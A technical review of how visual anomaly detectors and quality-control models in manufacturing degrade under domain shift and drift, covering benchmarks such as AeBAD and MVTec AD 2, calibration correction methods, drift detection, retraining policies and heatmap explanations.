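Inspectors examine the blades of an aircraft engine through small holes in its casing, so the view and the light depend on where the hole is. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents AeBAD, a dataset of photographs and videos of blades that imitates this variation. The blades came from real engines or were full-size replicas, and the defects include broken edges, burned surfaces and grooves.

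For the main experiment, the team trained each detector on 521 photographs of undamaged single blades and tested it on four sets of good and damaged blades. One set had the same conditions as the training photographs. The other three had new backgrounds, new lighting or new viewpoints. The new viewpoints came from camera positions that mirrored those used in training. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors, averaged over five runs.

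| Detector | Training conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| RD4AD | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| NSA | 66.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| DRAEM | 64.0% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 62.3% |

RD4AD trains a "student" network to reproduce the features that a pretrained "teacher" network computes from good images. A large mismatch between their features indicates an anomaly. NSA and DRAEM learn from artificial defects.

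PatchCore's score fell by about one point with a new background or new lighting, and by 15 with a new viewpoint. RD4AD and MMR also lost most from the change of viewpoint, but both scored higher under new lighting than under the training conditions. New lighting is unlikely to make inspection easier in general. The blades in that set were probably easier to classify, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled even within one dataset.

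The heatmaps show that PatchCore and RD4AD marked undamaged metal as abnormal from the new viewpoints. PatchCore's AU-PRO, which measures how well the heatmap locates defects, fell only from 89.5% to 84.0%. One false hot spot can be enough to get a good blade rejected, even though it lowers AU-PRO only slightly.

MMR held up best. During training, it hides 40% of each image and learns to predict the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that changes in conditions affect the relations between a blade's parts less than they affect the appearance of any one part. They designed both MMR and the dataset, so their method had an advantage. However, Baitieva and colleagues ran their own tests of eight detectors on the AeBAD photographs, and MMR again did best.

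### Artificial changes to test photographs

Baitieva and colleagues also created shifts artificially. They trained eight detectors on ordinary photographs from BTAD, VAD and eight Real-IAD products, and altered only the test images, making one or two random changes to each. Some changes added blur or noise to imitate poor camera quality. Others altered the brightness and colours or added shadows. The rest imitated a displaced camera by rotating the image up to five degrees, cropping it or distorting its perspective. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

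The table compares these artificial changes with the real ones in AeBAD. The figures for AeBAD's new conditions are averages of the results for background, lighting and viewpoint.

| Detector | Three datasets, unaltered | Three datasets, altered | AeBAD, training conditions | AeBAD, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
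| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| SimpleNet | 80.7% | 56.5% | 60.4% | 52.1% |

On unaltered images, PatchCore and RD4AD scored within a point of each other, but after the artificial changes RD4AD did no better than guessing. Its PG2 fell from 44.7% to 2.0%, and PatchCore's fell from 40.9% to 14.2%, so almost all good parts would have gone back to the inspectors. The drop varied by product. PatchCore's PG2 fell from 39.0% to 0.7% on the Real-IAD products, but only from 16.5% to 13.0% on VAD, where it was already low.

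The artificial changes probably exaggerate the effect of a single new lamp. A new lamp affects all parts in much the same way, whereas the experiment changed each photograph differently, at random. A good part with a strong distortion could therefore score higher than a defective part with a mild one, which lowers AUROC. Cropping may also have cut some defects out of the picture, making them impossible to detect. The experiment better matches a plant where conditions vary from one part to the next, for instance because daylight reaches the line or parts arrive at different angles.

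The real changes in AeBAD lowered PatchCore's score by less than two points and GLASS's by 17. PatchCore's small loss is weak evidence of robustness, because its score was already low under the training conditions and the average combines three kinds of change that had different effects. Zhang and colleagues reported each kind separately and found the 15-point loss from new viewpoints.

Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore is more robust because it uses only the middle layers of the pretrained network, whereas RD4AD also uses the first. This can't be the whole explanation, because MMR also uses the first layer and came second under the artificial changes, while SimpleNet has a feature extractor similar to PatchCore's and lost 24 points.

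The team also points out that most of these detectors could be used to detect the shift itself, because they are sensitive to it. If the average score of a few hundred consecutive parts jumps from 10 to 14, a new lamp is a far more likely cause than hundreds of defects in a row.

### How much of a low score comes from the shift?

PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD but averages 71.0% over the four AeBAD test sets. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, warn against attributing the 28-point gap to the changed conditions, because the datasets also differ in products, defects, image geometry and general difficulty.

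PatchCore reached only 75.2% on the AeBAD test set without any shift, so new conditions do not explain 24 points of the 28-point gap. AeBAD is harder than MVTec AD even without a shift, because its training photographs show blades at different scales and from many angles, whereas the objects in MVTec AD are roughly aligned.

Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on AeBAD videos of blades filmed from four viewpoints and tested them on three videos from other viewpoints. PatchCore's AUROC on the three test videos was 71.1%, 86.0% and 55.1%. No test video came from the training viewpoints, so these figures don't show how much the change of viewpoint reduced performance.

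MVTec AD 2 contains eight products, including walnuts, cans and glass vials, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions. PatchCore's AU-PRO is 92.7% on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, November 2026) breaks down a detector's performance gap between two datasets, MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2, by lighting condition. The detector, INP-Former, summarises the normal patches of each test image in a few "prototypes", tries to rebuild the image's features from them, and counts badly rebuilt patches as anomalous. A single model covers all products. With the default six prototypes, its AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2.

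Under regular lighting alone, the AUROC on MVTec AD 2 was only 68.2%, so more than 31 of the 36 points were missing even without a change in lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera then compared each of the other conditions with regular lighting on the same products, for the default model and for a version with one prototype. Excluding a condition that existed for only one product, the average change in AUROC ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 6.7. Overexposure made little difference, while underexposure lowered the average for both versions.

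These averages hide at least one severe failure. Under one changed lighting condition, the one-prototype version fell from 92.7% to 55.3% on walnuts, and the default version fell from 94.7% to 56.7%. Lighting mattered little for fabric, but a plant that sorts walnuts could not rely on that result.

The figures for single products are rough, because each comes from one training run and is computed on only 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones. Sheet metal has four good images per condition, which makes 60 pairs of a good and a defective image, so each pair that changes order moves the AUROC by 1.7 points. The walnut result is unlikely to be due to chance, since both versions of the model failed and also did much worse under a second lighting condition. The result for vials in underexposed photographs is less certain, because the default version dropped from 82.7% to 52.0% while the other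 one improved.

The breakdown also somewhat understates how much changes in lighting reduce performance. Within one lighting condition, good and defective parts share the same light, so a rise in all their scores cancels out, as in the worked example. The default model's AUROC averages about 67% when calculated separately for each condition and product, but 63.4% when each product's images are pooled across conditions. Pooling also compares good parts under one lamp with defective parts under another, as a plant with a single threshold would have to do.

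Other detectors can be more sensitive to lighting. INP-Former takes its prototypes from the image under inspection, so a change of light affects the reference as well as the defect, while PatchCore compares every image with a fixed memory bank. MVTec AD 2 has two hidden test sets, one of which mixes lighting conditions. Liang and Osorio Rivera list published results for both sets, with AU-PRO calculated under a stricter limit of 5% false-positive pixels. At the higher of two image resolutions, PatchCore scored 41.9% on the ordinary hidden set and 35.8% on the mixed one. The score of EfficientAD, a detector built for speed, fell by more than a third, from 40.0% to 25.3%.

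### A model moved to new products

A change of product has a much larger effect than most changes in lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested an INP-Former model, which its developers had trained on Real-IAD, on the products in MVTec AD and VisA without adjusting it. They also adapted the model by retraining about 5% of its parameters on images of defect-free examples of the new products, for a quarter of the usual number of epochs.

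| Training | AUROC on MVTec AD | AUROC on VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Real-IAD only | 69.2% | 51.5% |
| Real-IAD, then brief adaptation | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Full training on the dataset itself | 99.7% | 98.9% |

On VisA, the unadjusted model was barely better than guessing. The cameras and lighting also differ between these datasets, so the new products may not account for all of the drop in performance. Adapting the model was easy and required no defective parts. The greater practical risk for a plant is failing to notice that a revised product requires the model to be adapted. A supplier may change a coating or move a printed label without anyone telling the person responsible for the inspection station.

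To adapt PatchCore to a new product, the plant builds a new memory bank from photographs of good units and sets a new threshold. Both methods assume that the plant can collect a full set of good examples, typically hundreds. Collecting them takes time when a line often changes products.

### SPARC: a correction from eight good photographs

SPARC, which Han and colleagues published in August 2026, needs at most eight photographs of good parts from the new lot and doesn't retrain the network. It aims to identify the ways good parts from that lot differ from one another and make the detector ignore such differences. It can be used with PatchCore.

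1. Somebody photographs *k* parts from the new lot, where *k* is between two and eight, and verifies that they are good.
2. The pretrained network turns each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. For each position in the grid, SPARC collects the *k* vectors and calculates their mean, *μ*.
3. It subtracts *μ* from each of the *k* vectors and determines the directions in which they differ. Because the differences from the mean add up to zero, *k* vectors can differ in at most *k* − 1 independent directions. Eight photographs therefore give up to seven directions, in a space that has 1,536 dimensions for the network in question.
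4. For every patch of a new photograph, SPARC takes the vector *f* at that position and removes the part of its deviation from *μ* that lies along those directions:

   *f*′ = *f* − *VVᵀ*(*f* − *μ*)

The columns of the matrix *V* are the directions, which have length one and are at right angles to each other.
5. It applies the same correction to the feature vectors of the original training photographs and rebuilds the memory bank from the corrected vectors. PatchCore then scores the corrected patches as usual.

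Suppose, for example, that two numbers describe a patch, and that two photographs of good parts give (4, 7) and (8, 7). The mean is (6, 7), and the photographs differ only in the first number, so SPARC sets the first number to 6 in every vector and leaves the second alone. A good part that an unusual reflection has moved to (11, 7) becomes (6, 7) and no longer stands out. A scratched part at (5, 12) becomes (6, 12), which is still far from normal. But a stain that changed only the first number would disappear from the data.

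The method therefore assumes that any difference among the good photographs is irrelevant to quality, which is only partly true. On MVTec AD 2, Han and colleagues found that the directions SPARC removes contained 11.9% of the squared length of defective patches' deviations, at least 26 times what they would expect if those deviations pointed in random directions. The correction still helped overall on that dataset, because it reduced the deviations of good patches more than those of defective patches.

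SPARC also assumes that parts appear in the same place in every photograph, since it treats each grid position separately. And it can miss a change that affects all the new photographs equally. For a new vector *f* and a stored vector *m* from the same position, the difference after correction is

*f*′ − *m*′ = (*I* − *VVᵀ*)(*f* − *m*)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The mean *μ* has dropped out. If a new lamp adds the same amount to every new vector, that amount remains in the difference, except for any portion that happens to lie along the removed directions. SPARC is therefore better suited to a lot photographed under varying light than to one photographed under a single new lamp.

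### Where SPARC gains little

With eight photographs per product, SPARC raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7% to 83.6%. The gain was 7.8 points with four photographs and 3.5 with two. Across the seven detectors whose image scores the correction can affect, the average gain on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD was 13.8 points.

PatchCore gained much less on AeBAD, rising from 64.1% to 66.3%. The blades there are not aligned, which conflicts with SPARC's assumption about position. But another detector, SubspaceAD, rose from 73.6% to 88.1% on the same photographs, so poor alignment doesn't rule out a large gain. On VisA, which has no deliberate shift, PatchCore lost 0.3 points. Its heatmaps improved little even on MVTec AD 2, where AU-PRO rose from 42.8% to 45.7%.

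The correction still seems to help when a few defective photographs are mistaken for good ones. When Han and colleagues replaced three of the eight good photographs with defective ones, PatchCore still gained 2.6 points on MVTec AD 2. With four replaced, it did worse than without the correction.

A more serious problem is that the test set can contain the same scenes as the eight calibration photographs. MVTec AD 2 includes several photographs of the same physical scene under different lighting, and these can be split between the two sets. Han and colleagues ran a second test that excluded every photograph of a scene used for calibration. PatchCore's gain shrank from 14.8 points to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 2.1 over five random choices of photographs, which makes it indistinguishable from zero.

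The formula for the correction suggests why. It removes every direction in which the eight calibration photographs differ from *μ*, so all eight become exactly *μ*. Another photograph of one of these good parts under different light will probably also end up close to *μ*, and the detector will correctly score it as very normal. New parts benefit much less. This resembles the leakage in bearing tests, where a model did well on new recordings of bearings it had been trained on.

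Han and colleagues see the first test as the intended use, in which a plant uses a few parts from the incoming lot to calibrate the inspection of the rest. But a production line normally photographs each part only once, so the second test is closer to what most plants would experience.

The same doubt applies to the comparisons with other methods. SPARC raised AUROC by an average of 12.9 points for PatchCore and two similar detectors. Two other methods used the same eight photographs, one to adjust the network's internal averages and the other to match the overall spread of the features, and each raised AUROC by less than two points on average. In another control, calibrating with photographs from the original training set barely helped. The team concluded that the correction captures something specific to the new lot. But both experiments used the test with recurring scenes, so part of what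 SPARC captured may have been specific to the eight parts.

Some detectors did keep a gain in the stricter test. SubspaceAD improved from 71.9% to 77.3%, and its AU-PRO rose from 61.2% to 67.9%. It uses a much larger pretrained network than PatchCore, but the experiment doesn't show whether that explains the gain.

A plant that wants to try SPARC also needs more than eight photographs of good parts. The correction changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The calibration photographs can't help set a new one, because they all now have the same features and so the same score. The plant has to photograph more good parts from the new lot, score them with the corrected detector and set the threshold from those results.

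## Drift over time and errors made with high confidence

A factory may use a model for years while machines wear, suppliers change and sensors age. Distribution shift that develops over time in a running system is called drift. It can be harder to spot than a new lamp or a new product, because the change may not happen on any particular day.

### Sensor drift, input drift and concept drift

Sensor drift is a change in the instrument. For example, an ageing oven thermometer may come to read 3 °C too high, although the oven and the product have not changed.

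Input drift is a change in the parts or the process. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) gives the example of changes in yarn lots, dye batches and patterns, after which a good carpet no longer looks like the ones in the training set.

In concept drift, the same input comes to correspond to a different outcome. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the quality of a chemical product from laboratory values of its raw materials. A small process change made to improve efficiency can alter how those values affect the product, so that a raw material with the same values gives a different result.

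The difference between input drift and concept drift can be written with two factors:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

Input drift changes *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs, and concept drift changes *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label for a given input. Pham and colleagues use these definitions but warn that other researchers use the terms interchangeably. Sensor drift can change both. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too high, a reading of 200 °C means the true temperature is 197 °C, which may be too cold. This looks like concept drift in the data, but the plant should recalibrate the thermometer before retraining the model.

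### Why a failure can go unnoticed

A plant needs the true labels of recent parts to measure a model's current error rate. Inspectors who recheck rejected parts soon find the false rejects. But if nobody rechecks the parts that the model passed, the plant may learn of a missed defect only from a customer's complaint months later, or never.

Spot checks help, but they reveal problems slowly. In the earlier example of a dimmer lamp, the escape rate rose from 2.3% to 30.9%. If 100 of 100,000 parts a day are defective, about 31 escape each day instead of two. An inspector who rechecks 500 randomly chosen passed parts a day would find one escape about every six days, compared with one every three months before the change. It could take weeks to be sure something was wrong.

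The same shortage of labels limits automatic drift detectors. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, explain that detectors which track the error rate need quick feedback on each prediction. Detectors that compare old and new inputs need no labels, but they can raise false alarms because many input changes don't make predictions worse. They also miss concept drift if the mix of inputs stays the same.

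### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually gives a confidence along with its label. The network turns its scores *z* into numbers that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

and the largest of these is its confidence. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of correct decisions. Of 1,000 decisions made at 95% confidence, about 50 should be wrong. If 290 are wrong, the model is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

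The expected calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, an engineer groups the network's decisions by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number *T* before applying the formula above. With two labels and scores of 3 and 0, setting *T* = 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82% but leaves the label unchanged. The engineer chooses the *T* that gives the best match on held-back examples, so the correction is fitted to old data.

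Calibration on old data does not carry over to new data, because it is an average over a particular mix of inputs. Suppose that the 1,000 decisions at 95% confidence concern 900 shiny parts, of which the model gets 98% right, and 100 matt parts, of which it gets 68% right. It gets 882 + 68 = 950 right in total, so it is calibrated. If the plant switches to 100 shiny and 900 matt parts, the model gets only 98 + 612 = 710 right. Its accuracy falls to 71% while its confidence stays at 95%, even though it is as good at each kind of part as before.

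When concept drift changes the correct label for an input, a network with fixed parameters still gives that input the same prediction with the same confidence.

### Three years of gas-sensor readings

*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which both accuracy and calibration got worse over time. The data were 13,910 measurements that researchers in San Diego had made on an industrial test rig over 36 months. The task was to tell from 16 sensors which of six gases was present. Over this period the sensors aged and outside conditions varied.

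Jourdan and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the measurements from the first ten months. They tested performance without drift on the other half, and performance with drift on the remaining 26 months. The models included a support vector machine, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method, a random forest and a small neural network. They also tried two ways of improving the neural network's confidence values, one of which averages ten separately trained networks.

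Every algorithm became much less accurate as drift increased. All were well calibrated on data from the first ten months, but their calibration then became much worse. The random forest kept its calibration best, followed by the support vector machine and the group of ten networks. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the members of a group each overfit to different aspects of the training data, so their predictions differ more on unfamiliar data and their average confidence falls.

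The random forest's advantage was therefore that its falling confidence gave some warning, although the forest was still much less accurate than at the start. The experiment covers only one test rig and one task, and calibration varied more between repeated runs with drift than without it.

### Confident errors on wooden sticks and glass bottles

In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) later found the same problem in two real inspection systems, working with the Montreal company Sycodal. One classifier checks the print on popsicle sticks, and the other looks for damaged glass bottles. Each had about 1,200 images for training and validation. The production images, 356 of sticks and 455 of bottles, came from periods of on-site testing when the models did especially badly, so results on them don't show typical performance.

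The team applied temperature scaling and then set confidence thresholds of 79% for sticks and 58% for bottles. The table also gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detected defects that are real) and recall (the share of real defects that the model detects).

| | Sticks, validation | Sticks, production | Bottles, validation | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 93.2% | 45.7% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
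| Wrong decisions | 5.4% | 23.7% | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| Wrong decisions above the confidence threshold | 3.3% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 30.5% |

On the bottle line, 93% of the wrong decisions in production had confidence above the threshold, compared with 59% in validation. The threshold was lenient, since confidence can't be below 50% when there are only two labels, but this alone doesn't explain the increase because the same threshold was used in validation.

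Experts then looked for the causes and found that a slightly damaged ink dispenser had begun to smudge the print on the sticks, a defect missing from the training data. On the bottle line, the ambient light no longer suited the camera's exposure, and some bottles had a new defect, an open mark in the body. The models' decisions on these bottles were almost random.

### CDSeer: detecting drift with few labels

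CDSeer, the method that Pham and colleagues developed with Ericsson, is meant to detect concept drift without labels for every input. It works with any classifier:

1. The installed model and a second "inspector" model both predict a label for each new data point.
2. CDSeer sorts the latest 1,000 points into clusters of similar ones and asks an expert to label one point from each. The expert can skip some, or choose an easier point from the same cluster.
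3. An algorithm spreads the 15 most recent expert labels to similar points among the 1,000, and CDSeer retrains the inspector on the result.
4. If the two models start to disagree more often, CDSeer raises an alarm.

The team tested it on a month of data from routers at hundreds of sites, where the task was to predict congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades had caused two concept drifts. The comparison included the Page-Hinkley test, which tracks the model's error rate and so needs every label, and ECHO, an earlier method that requires labels when its own model has low confidence. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drifts detected.

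| Method | Labels needed | Precision | Recall | Model accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley test | 100% | 100% | 50% | 97.9% |
| ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 96.8% |

Since there were two drifts to find, these figures imply that CDSeer raised about one false alarm during the month and ECHO about a dozen. CDSeer also sent the experts far fewer requests for labels, 80 compared with 22,459 for ECHO.

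The model was 96.6% accurate without drift detection, only 0.2 points less than with it. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because congestion made up less than 4.1% of the data.

Two drifts in one month of telecoms data are also weak evidence of how CDSeer would perform in a factory. On a line where one part in a thousand is defective, six labels per 1,000 parts would rarely include a defective one, so CDSeer would probably be slow to detect a rise in defective parts passing inspection. An expert can label a photograph in seconds, but may have to stop the machine and open it to label a vibration recording.

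### The dilemma in retraining

After a drift alarm, the plant can wait for true labels before retraining the model, but the stale model stays in use in the meantime. Retraining on the model's own recent decisions is faster but can reinforce its errors. For example, if the model passed a smudged print as good, the training program uses "good" as the correct label and adjusts the parameters to make that answer more likely.

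Abbassi and colleagues tried to keep the speed while avoiding most of the errors. Their method first discards low-confidence decisions. It then summarises each remaining image by its colours and by features from a second network, and discards images too far from the original training data. It retrains the model on the rest, using the model's own labels. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Sticks, old validation images | Sticks, production | Bottles, old validation images | Bottles, production |
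|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on all its own decisions | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Retrained on filtered decisions | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered retraining made the bottle model worse on both old and new images. Filtering prevented this and raised the stick model's score in production by 14 points, but lowered its score on the old images by five points.

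However, neither model came close to the 90% in validation that the engineers required before putting a model into production. About 15% of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also discards most examples of a new defect, so the model can't learn to recognise it this way. For the sticks, repairing the ink dispenser would have been the better remedy.

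Another option is to use the verdicts inspectors already give when they recheck rejected parts. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, an inspector marks a false reject as normal, and the program adds the unfamiliar patches of its image to PatchCore's memory bank. The correction takes effect at once, whereas retraining and revalidating a model in a regulated plant can take weeks to months. Starting from ten good photographs per product, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with a full training set, and significantly improved results on 12 of the 15 MVTec AD categories.

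The experiment used the correct labels in place of real inspectors' judgments, so it doesn't show what happens when inspectors make mistakes. All the gain came from correcting false rejects. Removing stored patches that resembled a missed defect had almost no effect, so the method offers little help with missed defects.

### Retrain, alert or roll back?

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, November 2026) sets out rules for choosing between three responses to drift. The system retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the examples in the training window have true labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has signalled drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the old model.

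During its trial, a retrained model handles 20% of the inputs and then all of them, with the old model in reserve. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common label, or if the inputs look corrupted. It checks for corrupted inputs because a faulty sensor's readings can look like drift, and a model retrained on them would be wrong again once someone repaired the sensor.

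These precautions take time. In the main experiments, each label arrived 800 inputs late and retraining needed 1,890 labelled examples from after the change, so retraining could not start until at least 2,690 inputs after the change. The trial took another 3,700 inputs. The total of 6,390 is almost 13 days of production on a line that makes 500 parts a day. The rules also assume that true labels eventually arrive, which they may not if nobody rechecks passed parts.

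Sadeghian and colleagues compared the rules with simpler policies on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and weather, but none from a factory. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, measured in errors. The results did not support the team's expectation that the three-way choice would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies. When the penalty for retraining equalled one error, the new rules did not achieve a higher average score on any stream than the better of two simple policies, retraining at fixed intervals or after every drift signal. Retraining at fixed intervals also beat never retraining on 12 of the 13 streams.

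The new rules did better when the penalty for retraining was high. On four streams they beat both simple policies and never retraining over a range of penalties, which on one stream ran from 237 to 961 errors per retraining. A factory could well be in such a range if every new version needs fresh approval. But the score counts a false reject and an escape as equally bad, so a plant would have to repeat the calculation with its own costs.

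The tests did not show that rollback helps against corrupted data. On a stream with corruption too subtle for the input checks to detect, the system rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. It still scored about 26,000 points lower over some 539,000 predictions than the policy of retraining after every signal. One likely reason is that the rules allowed it fewer labelled examples for retraining.

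### Few studies follow a model for months

Few public studies from 2025 or 2026 follow an installed factory model for months, and none of those described here measures a neural network's false rejects and escapes for that long. According to Fraunhofer ICNAP's *Monitoring & Retraining of AI in Production* (2026), most work on AI for quality control stops after initial development and release. Secrecy is another obstacle. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which predicts quality in a sintering plant, withholds the raw data to protect industrial privacy, and Abbassi and colleagues could not share their images either.

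The longest record comes from the German company Merck. Gao and colleagues used data from about 1,200 batches of a semiconductor chemical made over five years, during which a supplier moved production to another site. In one example, the predictions closely matched the measured quality from July to December but got worse between January and May. The team tested different retraining schedules on the historical data. Retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, without searching for new model settings each time worked best for both sudden and gradual drift.

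The model was a random forest, so the result may not apply to neural networks. The result also depended on the plant measuring the quality of its finished batches, which regularly supplied true labels. An inspection line that doesn't recheck passed parts couldn't use the same schedule.

Gao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to give each prediction a range, with a width based on the model's errors on held-back batches. A plant can then avoid a combination of raw materials if part of the range lies outside the quality limits. Such ranges are normally guaranteed to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, but the guarantee assumes that new batches resemble the held-back ones, so drift can undermine it too.

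In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained two small neural networks to predict a pressure difference in the air preheater of a 660-megawatt coal plant from eight temperature and oxygen readings. The networks explained 98% of the variation in test data from January, but on April data both failed between 7 and 10 April. The team counted a network as failed once its daily error had been more than twice the test error three times in a row. The plant measures the true pressure difference continuously, so a failure like this would show up within days.

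Retraining on a few days of recent data brought the error back to about its January level in the best cases. Adjusting all the network's layers worked best with eight-day batches. For five-day batches, Ashraf and colleagues recommend combining several networks, although they report lower errors from adjusting only the last layer.

The study can't show how long the networks would have lasted, because it has no data from February or March. The interval between readings also changed from ten minutes to eight, which may have contributed to the failure.

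## What explanations show and whether they help inspectors

When a model rejects a part or raises an alarm, an inspector or operator often has to decide whether to act on it. An explanation is extra output meant to help with that decision, usually a heatmap over the photograph or a ranking of the sensors. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos*, expect an explainable model to give "appropriate and faithful reasons" for its decisions. Three separate questions are involved:

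- Does the explanation describe what the model computed? This property is called faithfulness.
- Does it name the cause of the defect or fault?
- Does it improve the user's decision?

A heatmap can correctly show why a model rejected a part without showing the defect or helping the inspector. Suppose a cracked part also has a bright reflection on it, and PatchCore rejects the part because the reflection is the most unusual patch. The heatmap correctly marks the reflection as the source of the score, but it doesn't show the crack. An inspector who looks at the marked spot and sees only glare may then pass the part. Without the heatmap, the inspector might have searched the whole part and found the crack.

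### Anomaly maps

An anomaly map colours each part of an image by how far it departs from normal. PatchCore's heatmap, for example, colours patches by their distance from normal, while an autoencoder's map colours each pixel by how much it differs from its reconstruction.

These maps are largely faithful because the model calculates its score from the same numbers. The colours can still mislead if the program stretches the colour scale to fit each photograph, because the least normal patch of a good part then also appears bright red.

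As in the earlier solder joint example, an anomaly map shows the inspector where the deviation is and how large it is, but not what is wrong.

### Gradient-based heatmaps

A classifier has no list of distances to colour, so its heatmap needs an additional calculation. Many methods resemble Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, the rates at which an output changes when a value inside the network changes slightly:

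1. The network processes the photograph. One of its last layers produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers that are high where a certain visual pattern appears.
2. The engineer chooses the output to explain, *y*, such as the score for "defective".
3. The program calculates how much *y* would change if each number in feature map *k* rose slightly, and averages the results over the *M* cells of the grid. This gives the map a weight:

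   *aₖ* = (1/*M*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*

   where *Aᵏᵢⱼ* is the value of map *k* in row *i* and column *j*.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

Suppose one map responds to dark spots and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to printed edges and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 in the two maps gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it is coloured. A cell with values 0 and 5 gets −1.0, which becomes zero.

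The result is less directly tied to the verdict than an anomaly map. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while an inspector wants to know how the verdict would change if the spot were not there. If the "defective" output is already close to its maximum, darkening the spot further hardly changes it, so the gradient is small even though the spot caused the verdict. The grid is also coarse. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too large to outline a thin scratch.

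### Shapley values

Monitoring models take readings from many sensors, so operators want to know which sensors contributed to an alarm. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the alarm score among the sensors.

Suppose a model calculates an alarm score from two sensors, A and B. To find the score without a sensor, the explanation program replaces that sensor's reading with a normal one. The score is 0 with both readings replaced, 0.2 with only A's actual reading, 0.4 with only B's and 1.0 with both. Together, the actual readings raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the amount each sensor adds depends on which reading the program restores first.

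| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two values add up to the alarm score of 1.0. A contributes 0.2 alone and B contributes 0.4 alone, and each value also includes half of the remaining 0.4.

B's larger Shapley value doesn't mean that B is probably the faulty sensor. Suppose A measures the liquid level in a tank and B measures the flow into it. If A gets stuck at a low reading, the controller lets in more liquid, and B correctly reports an unusually high flow. If the tank leaks instead, A correctly reports a low level, the controller again lets in more liquid, and B correctly reports the high flow. The readings at the moment of the alarm can be identical in the two cases. If they are, the model gives the same four scores, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B both times,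 even though B is working correctly in both cases.

The values also depend on which normal readings the program uses as replacements. Some mixtures of actual and normal readings may never occur in the plant, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

With *n* sensors there are 2ⁿ combinations to score, or about nine quadrillion for the 53 variables of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The widely used method SHAP therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

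### Testing faithfulness

A simple test of a heatmap is to cover a region of the photograph with a grey square and run the model again. If the heatmap is faithful, covering a highlighted region should change the output more than covering another region of the same size. The test works less well for an anomaly detector, because a grey square is itself an anomaly. An engineer could instead paste in the same region from a photograph of a defect-free part, provided the two photographs are aligned.

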